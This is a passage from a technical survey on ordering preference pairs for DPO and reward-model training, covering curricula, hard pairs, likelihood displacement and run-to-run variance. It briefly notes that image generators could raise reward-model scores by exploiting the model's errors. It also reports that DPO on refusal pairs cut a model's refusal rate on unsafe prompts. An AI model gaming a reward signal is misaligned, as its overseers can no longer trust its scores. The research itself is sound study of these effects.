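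The accuracy gain, about 2 points, came from updating the reference model. With both updates and growing pools, the gap between the log-probabilities of safe and unsafe responses grew to about 2.5 times its size under ordinary DPO, close to the factor of three that the idealized calculation gives for three rounds. The gap jumped at the start of each stage, which the researchers attribute to the new level of difficulty. However, resetting the margins to zero would produce a similar jump even if every stage had the same difficulty.

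The full method's advantage over ordinary DPO grew with model size. Compared with ordinary DPO, it reduced harmful answers by 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 points at 4 billion and 29 points at 8 billion. But these runs used one seed and combined sorting with the growing pool and the updates, so they don't contradict the theory that larger networks gain less from sorting.

### Easy pairs first in image generation

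Croitoru and colleagues also kept the reference model fixed. They generated 500 images for each prompt and scored them with a reward model. Pairs with a large difference in score counted as easy. Training began with the easiest of five groups of pairs and added another group every 400 steps. From step 1,600 to step 10,000, the image generator trained on pairs of every difficulty, so 84% of the run was ordinary mixed training.

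The curriculum scored higher than DPO on randomly sampled pairs in all 12 comparisons, which covered two image generators, two sets of prompts and three goals. Each score was the average of three runs. The largest gain, from 0.299 to 0.324 on a measure of human preference, was about twenty times the standard deviation between runs, while the smallest was less than one standard deviation.

These scores came from the same kind of reward model that had labeled the training pairs, so the generators could have raised their scores by exploiting its errors. Nine people therefore rated images from each method on a scale of 1 to 5. The average rating for how well the images matched their prompts rose from 2.85 to 3.44 for one generator and from 2.82 to 3.18 for the other.

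The learning rate stayed constant, whereas in many curricula it falls, so later pairs get smaller updates. But easy pairs still came up more often, and the researchers excluded the hardest pairs by setting a minimum score difference. The experiments also lack the random-order control that Wu and colleagues used, so the results can't show whether difficulty mattered.

### Sorting by two kinds of difficulty

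Curri-DPO orders pairs only by the difference between the two responses. Li, Geng and colleagues also consider how complex the prompt is. They divide each measure into three levels, which gives a 3 × 3 grid. The curriculum starts in the corner with simple prompts and clearly different responses, and moves toward the opposite corner, which has complex prompts and responses of similar quality. Several routes through the grid are possible.

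Measures of prompt complexity and response difference are almost unrelated, so sorting by response difference alone leaves simple and complex prompts mixed at every stage. Li and colleagues argue that each kind of difficulty adds its own variance to the gradients, so sorting by both should make the updates within a stage more consistent.

The law of total variance shows what this argument can and cannot support. If g is the gradient from one pair,

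Var(g) = average variance within stages + variance between the stages' average gradients.

Sorting lowers the variance of updates within a stage only by making their average direction change more from one stage to the next. The lower variance is an equally good argument for hard-to-easy order, which has the same stages and therefore the same variance within them. It is a reason to group similar pairs, but showing the easy groups first needs a separate justification.

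Li and colleagues tested their method on UltraFeedback, with five seeds for each condition.

| Training | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 8.15 |
| Stages filled at random | 8.08 |
| Stages sorted by one kind of difficulty | 8.28 |
| Stages sorted by both kinds | 8.48 |

The random stages are a useful control that the original Curri-DPO experiments lacked. They follow the staged procedure, including updates to the reference model, but each stage contains pairs of every difficulty. The model trained this way scored slightly below ordinary DPO, so dividing the data into stages and updating the reference model did not help on their own. Sorting the pairs by one kind of difficulty added 0.20 to the random-stage score, and sorting by both kinds added 0.40.

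This makes it unlikely that updates to the reference model alone explain the benefit of staged curricula, but the control does not test sorting without those updates. Ordinary DPO keeps its reference model fixed, so the 0.33 difference between the first and last rows reflects several changes at once.

Random stages differ from sorted ones in both the order of difficulty and which pairs share a stage. In the idealized DPO calculation, the grouping of pairs can affect the result even though the order of the groups cannot. Separating the two effects would require training on the same nine groups in reverse or random order. Pattnaik and colleagues did this with three groups in hard-to-easy order and found that easy-to-hard order worked better, but their test was much smaller.

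### Mixing some earlier pairs into each stage

Li and colleagues also found that adding 20% of the previous stage's pairs to each new stage raised the two-way curriculum's score from 8.38 to 8.48. Without this overlap, the curriculum scored only 0.10 higher than sorting by one kind of difficulty.

The 0.10 increase is small but consistent with the Curriculum-RLAIF experiments, where overlapping stages did as well as precisely sorted ones. The repeated pairs may reduce forgetting of the previous stage.

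The overlap could also help simply by giving the model extra training on the repeated pairs. A fair test would repeat the same number of pairs within their original stage. If that raised the score just as much, the benefit would come from repetition rather than mixing.

### Ordering reward models instead of pairs

CurriPO has a similar name to Curri-DPO but orders trained reward models instead of preference pairs. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a separate reward model for each of up to 100 simulated users, who preferred different styles of movement in a simulated robot. They then looked for the best order in which to optimize a policy against these models.

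A user's satisfaction falls exponentially as the robot's movement departs from what that user wants, so a policy that barely moves gets almost no useful signal from a user who wants it to sprint. CurriPO first trains the policy for users whose preferences are within reach, and saves a copy after each stage. Before the next stage, it tests every saved policy with every reward model. It then considers only the users for whom some saved policy already does reasonably well, chooses the worst-served of them, and continues training from that policy.

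To test the effect of order, Kim and Choi shuffled the sequence of reward models that led to each of five hard-to-reach running speeds. They kept the number of stages and the training time per stage the same. Satisfaction is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Target speed | CurriPO's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 3.75 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 4.75 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
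| 5 | 0.45 | 0.13 |

At the highest speed, training directly on that user's reward model gave a satisfaction of 0.001, even with a larger training budget. Moving directly to the worst-served user at every stage, without requiring that a saved policy already does reasonably well, lowered average satisfaction from 0.365 to 0.208 across the experiments with 100 users.

These large effects of order are on the policy. The reward models stay the same throughout, and each already ranks at least 90% of held-out pairs correctly. Order matters for the policy because it learns from its own behavior, so it must sometimes produce an easier behavior, such as running, before it can learn a harder one, such as sprinting. A reward model learns from fixed pairs, so it does not have to discover good responses first.

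### What carries over to an explicit reward model

The comparison of shuffled and sorted pairs in the safety experiments is the most relevant of these results because the reference model stayed fixed. It suggests that easy-to-hard order may have little effect on a reward model's accuracy on familiar kinds of pairs. Fang and colleagues found gains in accuracy with explicit reward models, but their task and measures of difficulty were very different, so both results can be right.

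The reduction in harmful answers is harder to apply to reward models because it describes what a model writes. The equivalent for a reward model would be better rankings of responses to unfamiliar dangerous requests. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training data would not show this improvement, just as it did not show the change in the DPO models.

The gains from updating the reference model are specific to DPO. A reward model trained in stages keeps the margins it has already learned, so later pairs that resemble earlier ones get smaller updates. A developer could imitate the reference update by subtracting the previous stage's scores before computing the loss, but the final margins would no longer correspond to the right probabilities. Suppose a margin of 2 correctly represents an 88% chance that a judge prefers one response. If three stages each add a margin of 2, the final margin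 is 6, and the model still ranks the two responses correctly but predicts a 99.8% chance instead of 88%.

Developers could try separating prompt complexity from response difference, as Li and colleagues did, and mixing earlier pairs into later stages when training an explicit reward model, since neither technique depends on a reference model. The gains of 0.20 and 0.40 on MT-Bench are a poor guide to the results they would get, because those runs also reset the margins during training and MT-Bench measures the quality of written answers, not the accuracy of scores.

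## Hard preference pairs: useful signal or label noise

Easy-to-hard order puts the hard pairs last, when the learning rate is often close to zero. Under the common cosine schedule, where the rate falls along half a cosine wave, the second half of the data gets 18% of the total step size and the last tenth gets 0.2%. Sorting can therefore work much like deleting the hardest pairs. If that is why it helps, a developer could get the same benefit by dropping those pairs and shuffling the rest.

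### Dropping hard pairs or leaving them until last

Gao and colleagues tested this with DPO. They ranked pairs by validation loss, the loss on a pair under models that did not train on it. They trained four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in three ways: on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easiest pairs in random order. The easiest pairs were half of UltraFeedback or 60% of Argilla, a smaller and cleaner dataset. Each run made one pass over its data, with three seeds per condition. A reward model compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts.

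In the sorted runs, which put the hard pairs last, performance fell when training reached them. On UltraFeedback, training on the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models. Easy pairs gave similar results whether sorted or shuffled, so Gao and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to leaving out hard pairs.

The researchers tested whether the drop came from forgetting, since the model stops seeing easy pairs as a sorted run progresses. They filled part of each batch with randomly chosen pairs to keep easy ones in the mix throughout. This did not help, and neither did raising or lowering the learning rate. Both checks used one model and the Argilla data.

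The SelectiveDPO method trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback in easy-to-hard order. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, it raised the win rate from 12.5% under ordinary DPO to 28.9% for Mistral 7B, and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama 3 8B. But Mistral's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 30.4 to 14.5, partly because it stopped giving answers in the required format. Training on 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6, so the discarded pairs had some value.

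### Wrong labels or limited capacity

Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs do harm mostly because they exceed the model's capacity, and less because their labels are wrong. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not help, but this is weak evidence because the reversal also flips correct labels. A more informative check corrected only the labels that conflicted with a strong reward model's scores, and the win rate rose by just 0.6 points for Mistral and 0.4 for Llama. This check misses any errors that the reward model shares with the labels.

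The strongest evidence for the capacity explanation comes from varying model size. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models on Argilla, ordered from easy to hard, with ten runs per size, and fitted a curve to find the point where performance peaked.

| Model size | Share of the data at the peak |
|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 64% |
| 7 billion | 71% |
| 14 billion | 81% |

The labels were the same for all three models, so label errors alone would not obviously move the peak. Larger models may be better at ranking mislabeled pairs last, which would also move it. Either way, some pairs that harm a small model help a larger one, so a cutoff chosen for a 7-billion-parameter model is a poor guide for a much larger reward model.

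Examples from the ranking suggest that both explanations are partly right. Around the 60% mark, the labels look correct but the tasks are hard, such as adding a 15-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino. At the very end, the labels look wrong. One prompt asks for punctuation in a short travel headline, and the response labeled as better adds a long description of the Alaskan coast, while the rejected one simply punctuates the headline.

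### Imitating the preferred response

Pang and colleagues measured difficulty by the gap between the two responses' ratings. They drew 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels in UltraFeedback and trained Llama 3 8B on each set with DPO. Performance was best with the widest gaps and declined as the gaps narrowed. The sets were equal in size, so the amount of data cannot explain the decline. The absolute quality of the responses seemed to matter less. When the researchers trained on pairs with tied ratings, it made less than a point of difference to the length-controlled win rate whether both responses were good or both were bad. (Length control adjusts for the judge's tendency to favor long answers.)

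Sorting all the pairs from easy to hard also worked better than random order, but this could be because sorting reduced training on hard pairs. Pang and colleagues used a cosine learning-rate schedule. If it covered the whole run, the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps, about 12% of the data, got only 0.3% of the total step size in sorted order, compared with about 12% in random order.

The researchers then compared three ways to finish a sorted run: continuing with DPO on the hardest pairs, dropping them, or switching to supervised fine-tuning on their preferred responses. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. It gave a notably better length-controlled win rate than dropping the pairs, with little loss in raw win rate. Pang and colleagues call this combination of DPO and fine-tuning MixDPO. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama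 3 8B.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| Ordinary DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9 | 30.4 |
| MixDPO, imitating pairs with a gap below 0.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| MixDPO, imitating pairs with a gap below 1 | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| MixDPO, imitating pairs with a gap below 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| MixDPO with the hardest and second-hardest tenths swapped | 8.7 | 30.3 |

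In the last row, the model was trained with DPO on the hardest tenth of pairs and by imitation on the next tenth. Its raw win rate was still almost double that of ordinary DPO, so most of the raw gain does not depend on excluding the hardest pairs from the DPO loss, although the length-controlled gain does seem to.

Imitating more pairs made the results worse. Moderately hard pairs may be more useful as comparisons than as examples to copy. A longer imitation stage may also overwrite what the model learned from DPO, since imitating every preferred response in UltraFeedback produced win rates below 3%.

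Neither way of handling hard pairs is reliably better than ordinary DPO. With Llama, MixDPO scored 16.6 on Arena-Hard, another test of chat quality, while ordinary DPO scored 20.4. When Pang and colleagues started from a Llama model that already followed instructions well, SelectiveDPO had a raw win rate of 1.1%, compared with 20.3% for DPO.

### Likelihood displacement

Pang and colleagues suspect that hard pairs harm DPO through likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less probable during training. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. If the preferred response goes from 20% to 10% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%, the ratio between them improves from 2 to 10, but 19 percentage points of probability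 move to other responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) shows that both probabilities also fall on test data.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, traced the problem to pairs whose responses have similar internal representations. A made-up example with three words illustrates the mechanism. Each word has two features, negation and emphasis, and the model learns to prefer "No" to "Never". Training pushes the model's internal state along the difference between the two words, which is (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1). Negation cancels out because both words have it. A push of size 5 has these effects:

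| Word | Features | Change in log-odds score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Never | (1, 1) | −5 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Yes | (−1, −0.5) | +2.5 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

"No" is now about 2,400 times as probable as "Never", up from 16 times, but the most likely answer is "Yes". Razin and colleagues saw the same effect in real models. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more probable.

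The effect can undo safety training. The researchers had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer unsafe prompts twice and trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the drop.

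They measured similarity by adding up the model's internal states over each response, giving H⁺ for the preferred response and H⁻ for the rejected one, and computing

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

In tests on groups of 512 pairs, a higher score consistently came with more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

However, displacement is a doubtful explanation for the harm that hard pairs do in general chat data. When Pang and colleagues removed the half of UltraFeedback with the highest CHES scores, the raw win rate fell from 16.8% to 11.9%. Three modified losses designed to prevent displacement also did worse than ordinary DPO. Displacement depends on how alike the two responses are, and responses in pairs with close ratings tended to be further apart in a separate model's representation of their text.

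### Why explicit reward models are less exposed

A reward model's scores do not have to add up to 1, so lowering both scores in a pair does not shift probability to a third response. The model also does not generate text, so it cannot start complying with unsafe requests.

It can still generalize badly from a pair. In a later paper, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derived how one training step changes the score of a new response when only the final linear layer is training:

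change in score = step size × gradient weight × h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)),

where h is the language model's internal representation of a response. In the three-word example, this would also raise the score of "Yes" above that of "No". A reward model needs other pairs, such as "No" against "Yes", to correct the mistake. But the formula also limits the damage from near-identical responses. Their representations almost cancel, so the update is small even if the label is wrong.

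The same paper compared explicit reward models with the implicit ones that DPO produces. Both kinds were trained to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed, and both ranked those responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit models were 100% accurate, but the implicit ones almost always preferred the wrong response, with about 2% accuracy. After training on UltraFeedback, explicit models were also usually better at ranking paraphrased or translated responses, but not at ranking mathematics or code.

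The implicit models relied more on a response's exact wording. Hard pairs may therefore harm an explicit reward model less than Gao and colleagues' results suggest, especially if the two responses differ by only a few words. Gao and colleagues say they validated their principle only for DPO.

### Training on easy data and testing on hard problems

Dropping hard pairs would cost little if a model could learn to handle them from easier ones. Two papers from 2024 supported a version of this idea. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained language models on easy questions, such as third-grade science, and tested them on hard ones. They measured success as

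supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised),

where each term is accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, hard data or none. If the three accuracies are 58%, 60% and 50%, easy data recovers 80% of the gap. The results were usually between 70% and 100%. Easy data could even be the better choice when hard questions were more expensive to label or had more label errors.

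One of their training methods closely resembles a reward model. It adds a linear layer to a frozen language model, scores each possible answer and picks the one with the highest score. But their data labeled correct answers instead of preferences.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to judge solutions to easier competition problems (levels 1 to 3 of 5), then used them to choose among solutions to problems at every level. The reward models improved on a simple majority vote, with the largest gains on the hard problems. In programming, using a reward model trained only on introductory problems to choose from 16 programs raised the share of interview-level problems solved to 10.7%, from 3.3% with a single program.

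Reinforcement learning gave a smaller gain. With a reward model trained on easy problems, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones.

A hard problem can produce an easy pair, in which one response is clearly better than the other. Sun and colleagues showed that a reward model can generalize to harder tasks, but they did not test whether it can separate two responses of nearly equal quality.

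Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, challenged the optimistic results. They estimated difficulty from the test results of thousands of language models, using a formula with the same shape as Bradley-Terry:

P(correct) = σ(ability of the model − difficulty of the question).

One study divided each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, trained seven models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighboring levels and less as the difference in difficulty grew, sometimes leaving a model worse than before training. This happened whether the training data was easier or harder than the test data, so neither could substitute for the other.

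The new difficulty scores had little relation to human measures such as school grade. Questions that are hard for people can include many that are easy for models, which may have made the earlier results look better. But some of the new experiments were very small. Each level of one science dataset had only 117 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of almost 5 points, and the researchers used a single seed. They trained only by supervised fine-tuning and left open whether a curriculum would help.

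Two papers suggest that the training method matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on small problems improved performance on larger ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning generalized best. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's feedback on its own answers. Training on grade-school problems gave average scores within two points of those from training on extremely hard problems, but both generally did worse than a varied mixture.

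The later studies weaken the case for training only on easy data, but none supports training only on hard data. A mixture of difficulties is the safer choice, although the only evidence from reward models comes from Sun and colleagues.

### Near-ties after the policy improves

Hard pairs become more important as the policy gets better, because its responses are more often close in quality. Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect. If the quality of a policy's responses is normally distributed, two random responses differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, but the best two of 16 differ by only 0.48. For a reward model trained only on pairs with wide quality gaps, the most important comparisons would be unlike any in its training data.

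A single mistake on a near-tie does little harm because the second-best response is almost as good as the best, but consistent mistakes are more serious. If a reward model consistently favors the longer response in near-ties, reinforcement learning will push the policy toward longer responses at every step, even though each error is small.

It is less clear that a reward model has to train on near-ties to judge them well. In the Curriculum-RLAIF experiments, accuracy rose most on the hardest pairs even though most of the training pairs were easier than the baseline's. But the rest were ordinary random pairs, so the model did not train on easy pairs alone. Gao and colleagues report that SelectiveDPO also improved the implicit reward model's accuracy on test pairs, but they give no separate figure for hard ones. RewardBench 2 is a harder test overall, but it changed several things besides the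 closeness of the responses.

### Shortcuts in easy pairs

A pair can be easy because the responses differ in some obvious way unrelated to quality. In the three Argilla pairs with the lowest validation loss, every rejected response has the same babyish tone, full of giggling and bouncing. A model can rank all three correctly from tone alone. In one of the three hardest pairs, the preferred response is written in a similar gushing style and the rejected one is a plain "Yes."

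These few examples suggest that validation loss partly measures whether a pair fits a shortcut the model has already learned. If the plain response is usually preferred, a pair labeled the other way will have a high loss, whether the label is wrong or the other response really is better. Removing all such pairs would also remove the correctly labeled ones that could teach the model not to rely on tone.

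Length may be another shortcut. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveDPO favors longer responses, although in their tests its advantage remained after they controlled for length. When Pang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama and a different judge, SelectiveDPO's raw win rate was 13.7 points higher than ordinary DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was 0.5 points lower.

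It is unclear whether easy pairs cause reward models to favor longer responses, because Gao and colleagues found that the length difference between preferred and rejected responses varied little with difficulty. To test this directly, one could train one reward model on easy pairs and another on the same number of reliably labeled hard pairs, then compare them on pairs where the better response is shorter.

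## How much two orderings of the same data differ by chance

Two reward models trained on the same pairs in different random orders end up slightly different, even though neither order is better. A gap between easy-to-hard and shuffled training is evidence of an order effect only if it is larger than these chance differences. Several of the experiments on preference data report no repeated runs, so estimates of these differences have to come from other work.

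### Optimizer memory

Part of the variation comes from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent moves the weights by the learning rate η times the current gradient. If the gradients stayed the same throughout, the weights after K steps would be

θ_K = θ_0 − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K),

and a sum has the same value in any order. Order matters only because each step changes the weights slightly, which changes the gradients that follow. That change is proportional to η, and the next update multiplies it by η again, so the effect of order is proportional to η². The two-pair example behaved this way, since steps a tenth as large made the gap about a hundred times smaller.

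With AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, the effect of order is proportional to η instead, as Sweeney (2026) shows in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*. AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients,

m_t = 0.9 m_{t−1} + 0.1 g_t,

and moves the weights along that average, after scaling each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. Each gradient therefore reaches the weights in installments: 10% at once, 9% at the next step, 8.1% at the one after. After n steps, a share of 1 − 0.9ⁿ has arrived. At the end of a 16-step window, the first gradient has a weight of 0.815 and the last a weight of 0.100.

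Suppose the window contains eight batches of mathematics and eight of code. The first eight batches have an average weight of 0.72 and the last eight 0.36, so whichever kind comes first has twice as much influence on the model's weights at the end of the window. This happens even if no batch's gradient changes along the way.

Sweeney confirmed the prediction by fine-tuning two language models, each with about a billion parameters, on blocks of text in both orders at five learning rates (η). The effect of swapping the blocks grew roughly as η^0.9 under AdamW and η² under plain gradient descent. Adding only a running average to plain gradient descent lowered the exponent from 1.99 to 1.00, so the memory this average provides is enough to cause the change.

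The result describes only a short window. The low weight of the last gradient is temporary, because the other 90% of it reaches the model's weights over the following steps. In a run of several thousand steps at a constant learning rate, only the last 21 batches would end with a weight below 0.9. Optimizer memory therefore doesn't make the easy half of a curriculum count twice as much as the hard half. As blocks get longer, the memory effect levels off while the η² effect keeps growing. Sweeney calculates that the coefficient of the η² effect is 0.39 times that of the memory effect for 16 steps and 168 times for 256, before taking the learning rate and the curvature of the loss into account. In a long curriculum, order probably matters mostly because early pairs change later gradients.

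Local effects can add up over a run. When windows are shuffled independently, their effects partly cancel, so the total over N windows grows with √N. A sorted order can push in the same direction in every window, and the total then grows with N. Over 100 windows, the total is 10 times the effect of one window for shuffled data and up to 100 times for sorted data. These rates assume that later training dampens earlier differences, and they stop applying once the weights have moved far from where they started.

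### A comparison with 25 shuffles per side

Sweeney also tested whether shuffling alone can reverse the result of a comparison, using two mixtures of mathematics and code, one split 50/50 and the other 70/30. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on each mixture in 25 runs of 512 steps, each with a different shuffle, and measured the loss on the same held-out text at the end of each run.

| Learning rate | Average gap in loss | Standard deviation between shuffles | Single-shuffle comparisons with the wrong sign |
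|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | +0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% |
| 0.0001 | +0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% |
| 0.0002 | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% |

The last column covers all 625 pairs of one run from each mixture. A pair has the wrong sign if the gap between its two runs has the opposite sign from the average gap at that learning rate. At the highest rate, a researcher with one run per mixture would have picked the wrong winner almost half the time.

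Even the average is uncertain there. With 25 runs per side, its standard error is about 0.0012, nearly as large as the gap itself, so 50 runs did not settle which mixture was better. The gaps are also tiny, and a developer might not care about a difference of a thousandth in loss. What matters for other experiments is the ratio of the gap to the noise. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the true gap is Δ, a comparison of two single runs has the wrong sign with probability

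Φ(−Δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Sweeney's three learning rates this gives 16%, 36% and 42%, close to the observed rates.

### Learning-rate decay

Easy-to-hard order puts the hard pairs last, so a falling learning rate gives them the smallest steps. How small those steps are depends on the schedule. With linear decay to zero, for example, the rate averages 7/8 of its peak over the first quarter of the data and 1/8 over the last. The table shows each quarter's share of the total step size under five schedules.

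| Schedule | First quarter (easiest) | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Linear decay to zero | 44% | 31% | 19% | 6% |
| Cosine decay to zero | 48% | 34% | 16% | 2% |
| Constant for 80% of the run, then linear decay to zero | 28% | 28% | 28% | 17% |
| Linear decay to a third of the peak | 34% | 28% | 22% | 16% |

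Sorting under a decaying rate therefore changes the weight of the hard pairs as well as their position.

In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text, either in random order or sorted by a quality score with the best text last. With a constant learning rate, sorting clearly lowered the loss on held-out text. The advantage shrank as they made the learning rate decay longer or deeper, and became negligible when the rate fell to 1/300 of its peak.

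That held-out text was of high quality, so the sorted runs finished training on the text most like it. Benchmarks are a better check, and the table gives average accuracy on eight of them.

| Learning rate | Random order | Best text last |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Constant, then a final decay | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with the last checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 |

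The third row shows one of two remedies that Luo and colleagues propose, averaging the weights of the last six checkpoints. This smooths out noise, as learning rate decay does, without shrinking the steps on the best data. The other remedy is a milder decay, to about a third of the peak learning rate. Together, they improved the average score by 1.64% over shuffled data with the standard decay. But the table has no error bars, and sorting did slightly better under cosine decay and slightly worse under the final decay, so differences of half a point may be noise.

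Other studies support the main finding. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes more than 250 runs that added a fixed amount of mathematical text to web text. Spreading the mathematics over more of the run gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end when the learning rate decayed throughout, but a higher one when the rate was constant. In all 19 sweeps of the decay length, the best result came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only in the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps. In a smaller example from the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), raising the share of curated text in the last tenth of training helped when the rate had stayed constant until then, and slightly hurt under cosine decay.

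The most influential position in a run may be slightly before the end. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that after a linear decay to zero, a model has its lowest loss on batches from slightly before the final phase. With a constant rate, or a decay to only a tenth of the peak, the model fits the last batches too closely. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) uses the finished model's loss on its training batches to decide where to place data. The paper tested the same high-quality text in different tenths of a run, and the best place was where the finished model had the lowest loss on its ordinary training batches. That point depends on the learning-rate schedule and on a timescale set by the learning rate, weight decay and batch size.

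The experiments on data placement tested where to put the best data, whereas an easy-to-hard curriculum for preference pairs ends with the noisiest labels. Luo and colleagues' remedies would increase the influence of both correct and incorrect labels, so they could make a reward model worse. A useful test would compare sorted and shuffled pairs under both constant and decaying learning rates. If sorting helps only with decay, this is probably because the hard pairs get less weight.

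### Differences between reward models trained on the same pairs

Each pair's margin also varied across the ten reward models that Wang and colleagues trained in different random orders. For the near-identical questions about a running routine, the average margin was almost zero and the standard deviation was 0.22, so the shuffle largely determined which question a model preferred. For a request for a singer's home address, the standard deviation was 0.99, but the average margin in favor of refusing was 9.16, so no plausible shuffle would reverse the preference. The standard deviation was greatest for pairs with very high or very low average margins, but chance mostly changes the ranking in pairs whose average margin is near zero.

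Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured the variation on a larger scale. They pretrained the language model T5 five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models, giving 25 models for each of three tasks at each of three model sizes. The models were almost equally accurate on data like the training data, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of those choices were presumably near-ties, but models from other pretraining runs also gave the chosen responses clearly lower scores. The models disagreed even more after a policy had trained against one of them.

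Machine-learning researchers use the term underspecification when several solutions look equally good on the training data and the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. The term comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Eisenstein and colleagues found much less disagreement between models that shared a pretraining run than between models that did not. Preference pairs are used only in fine-tuning, so their order probably accounts for the smaller part of the disagreement.

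Order alone can still determine how a model generalizes. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes image models that learned to judge whether two shapes were the same. They all started from the same pretrained weights, and only the grouping of the data into batches was random. In the two setups that generalized best, most of the five seeds did well on all three sets of unfamiliar shapes, while one or two did much worse on all three. The average describes none of these models well, and a single run per order could fall in either group.

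The most direct evidence from reward models is in a footnote to *ResponseRank*, which trained 8-billion-parameter reward models with the usual loss and changed only how pairs were grouped into batches. One version used random batches, and the other put pairs with different levels of annotator agreement together, which is a way of interleaving by difficulty. Over 30 seeds, the second version was 0.9 points more accurate on held-out pairs from the same dataset, a difference very unlikely to be chance. On RewardBench 2, it was 0.4 points better (p = 0.536).

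If these p-values come from ordinary t tests, the standard deviation between runs was about 2.5 points on RewardBench 2 and at most about 1 point on the familiar pairs. Not all of this variation comes from order, because each seed also changed the train-test split and which annotator supplied each training label. Thirty seeds per version were enough to detect a one-point difference on familiar pairs but not on unfamiliar ones.

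*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring layers trained on the same data on top of one frozen language model. The variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of at least 2. The margins between responses also varied, so the layers differed by more than a constant. Some of that variation could be a difference in scale, which would not change the rankings.

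Image classifiers show the same contrast between familiar and unfamiliar data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) concludes that most of the accuracy differences between seeds on a standard test are due to chance in which images the test contains. The classifiers' true accuracy varied by only about 0.03 points. Seeds made a larger real difference on tests that differed from the training data, and when fine-tuning was unstable. The accuracy of the fine-tuned language model BERT-large, for example, could vary by more than 15 points.

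Models trained with different seeds can have similar overall scores but differ more on some of the questions. *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, reports scores for models trained with SimPO and KTO, two methods related to DPO, using two seeds for each. The two SimPO models both scored 57.2% overall but differed by 2 points on the 200 questions about four events. The two KTO models differed by 2.5 points overall but by 6.5 points on those questions, where they scored 35.0% and 41.5%.

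### How many runs a comparison needs

Sweeney gives a standard formula for the number of runs per order:

n ≥ 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 (σ/Δ)².

Here Δ is the true difference between the orders and σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same order. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

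The table applies the formula to gaps from the preference experiments. The last column uses the formula for single-run comparisons.

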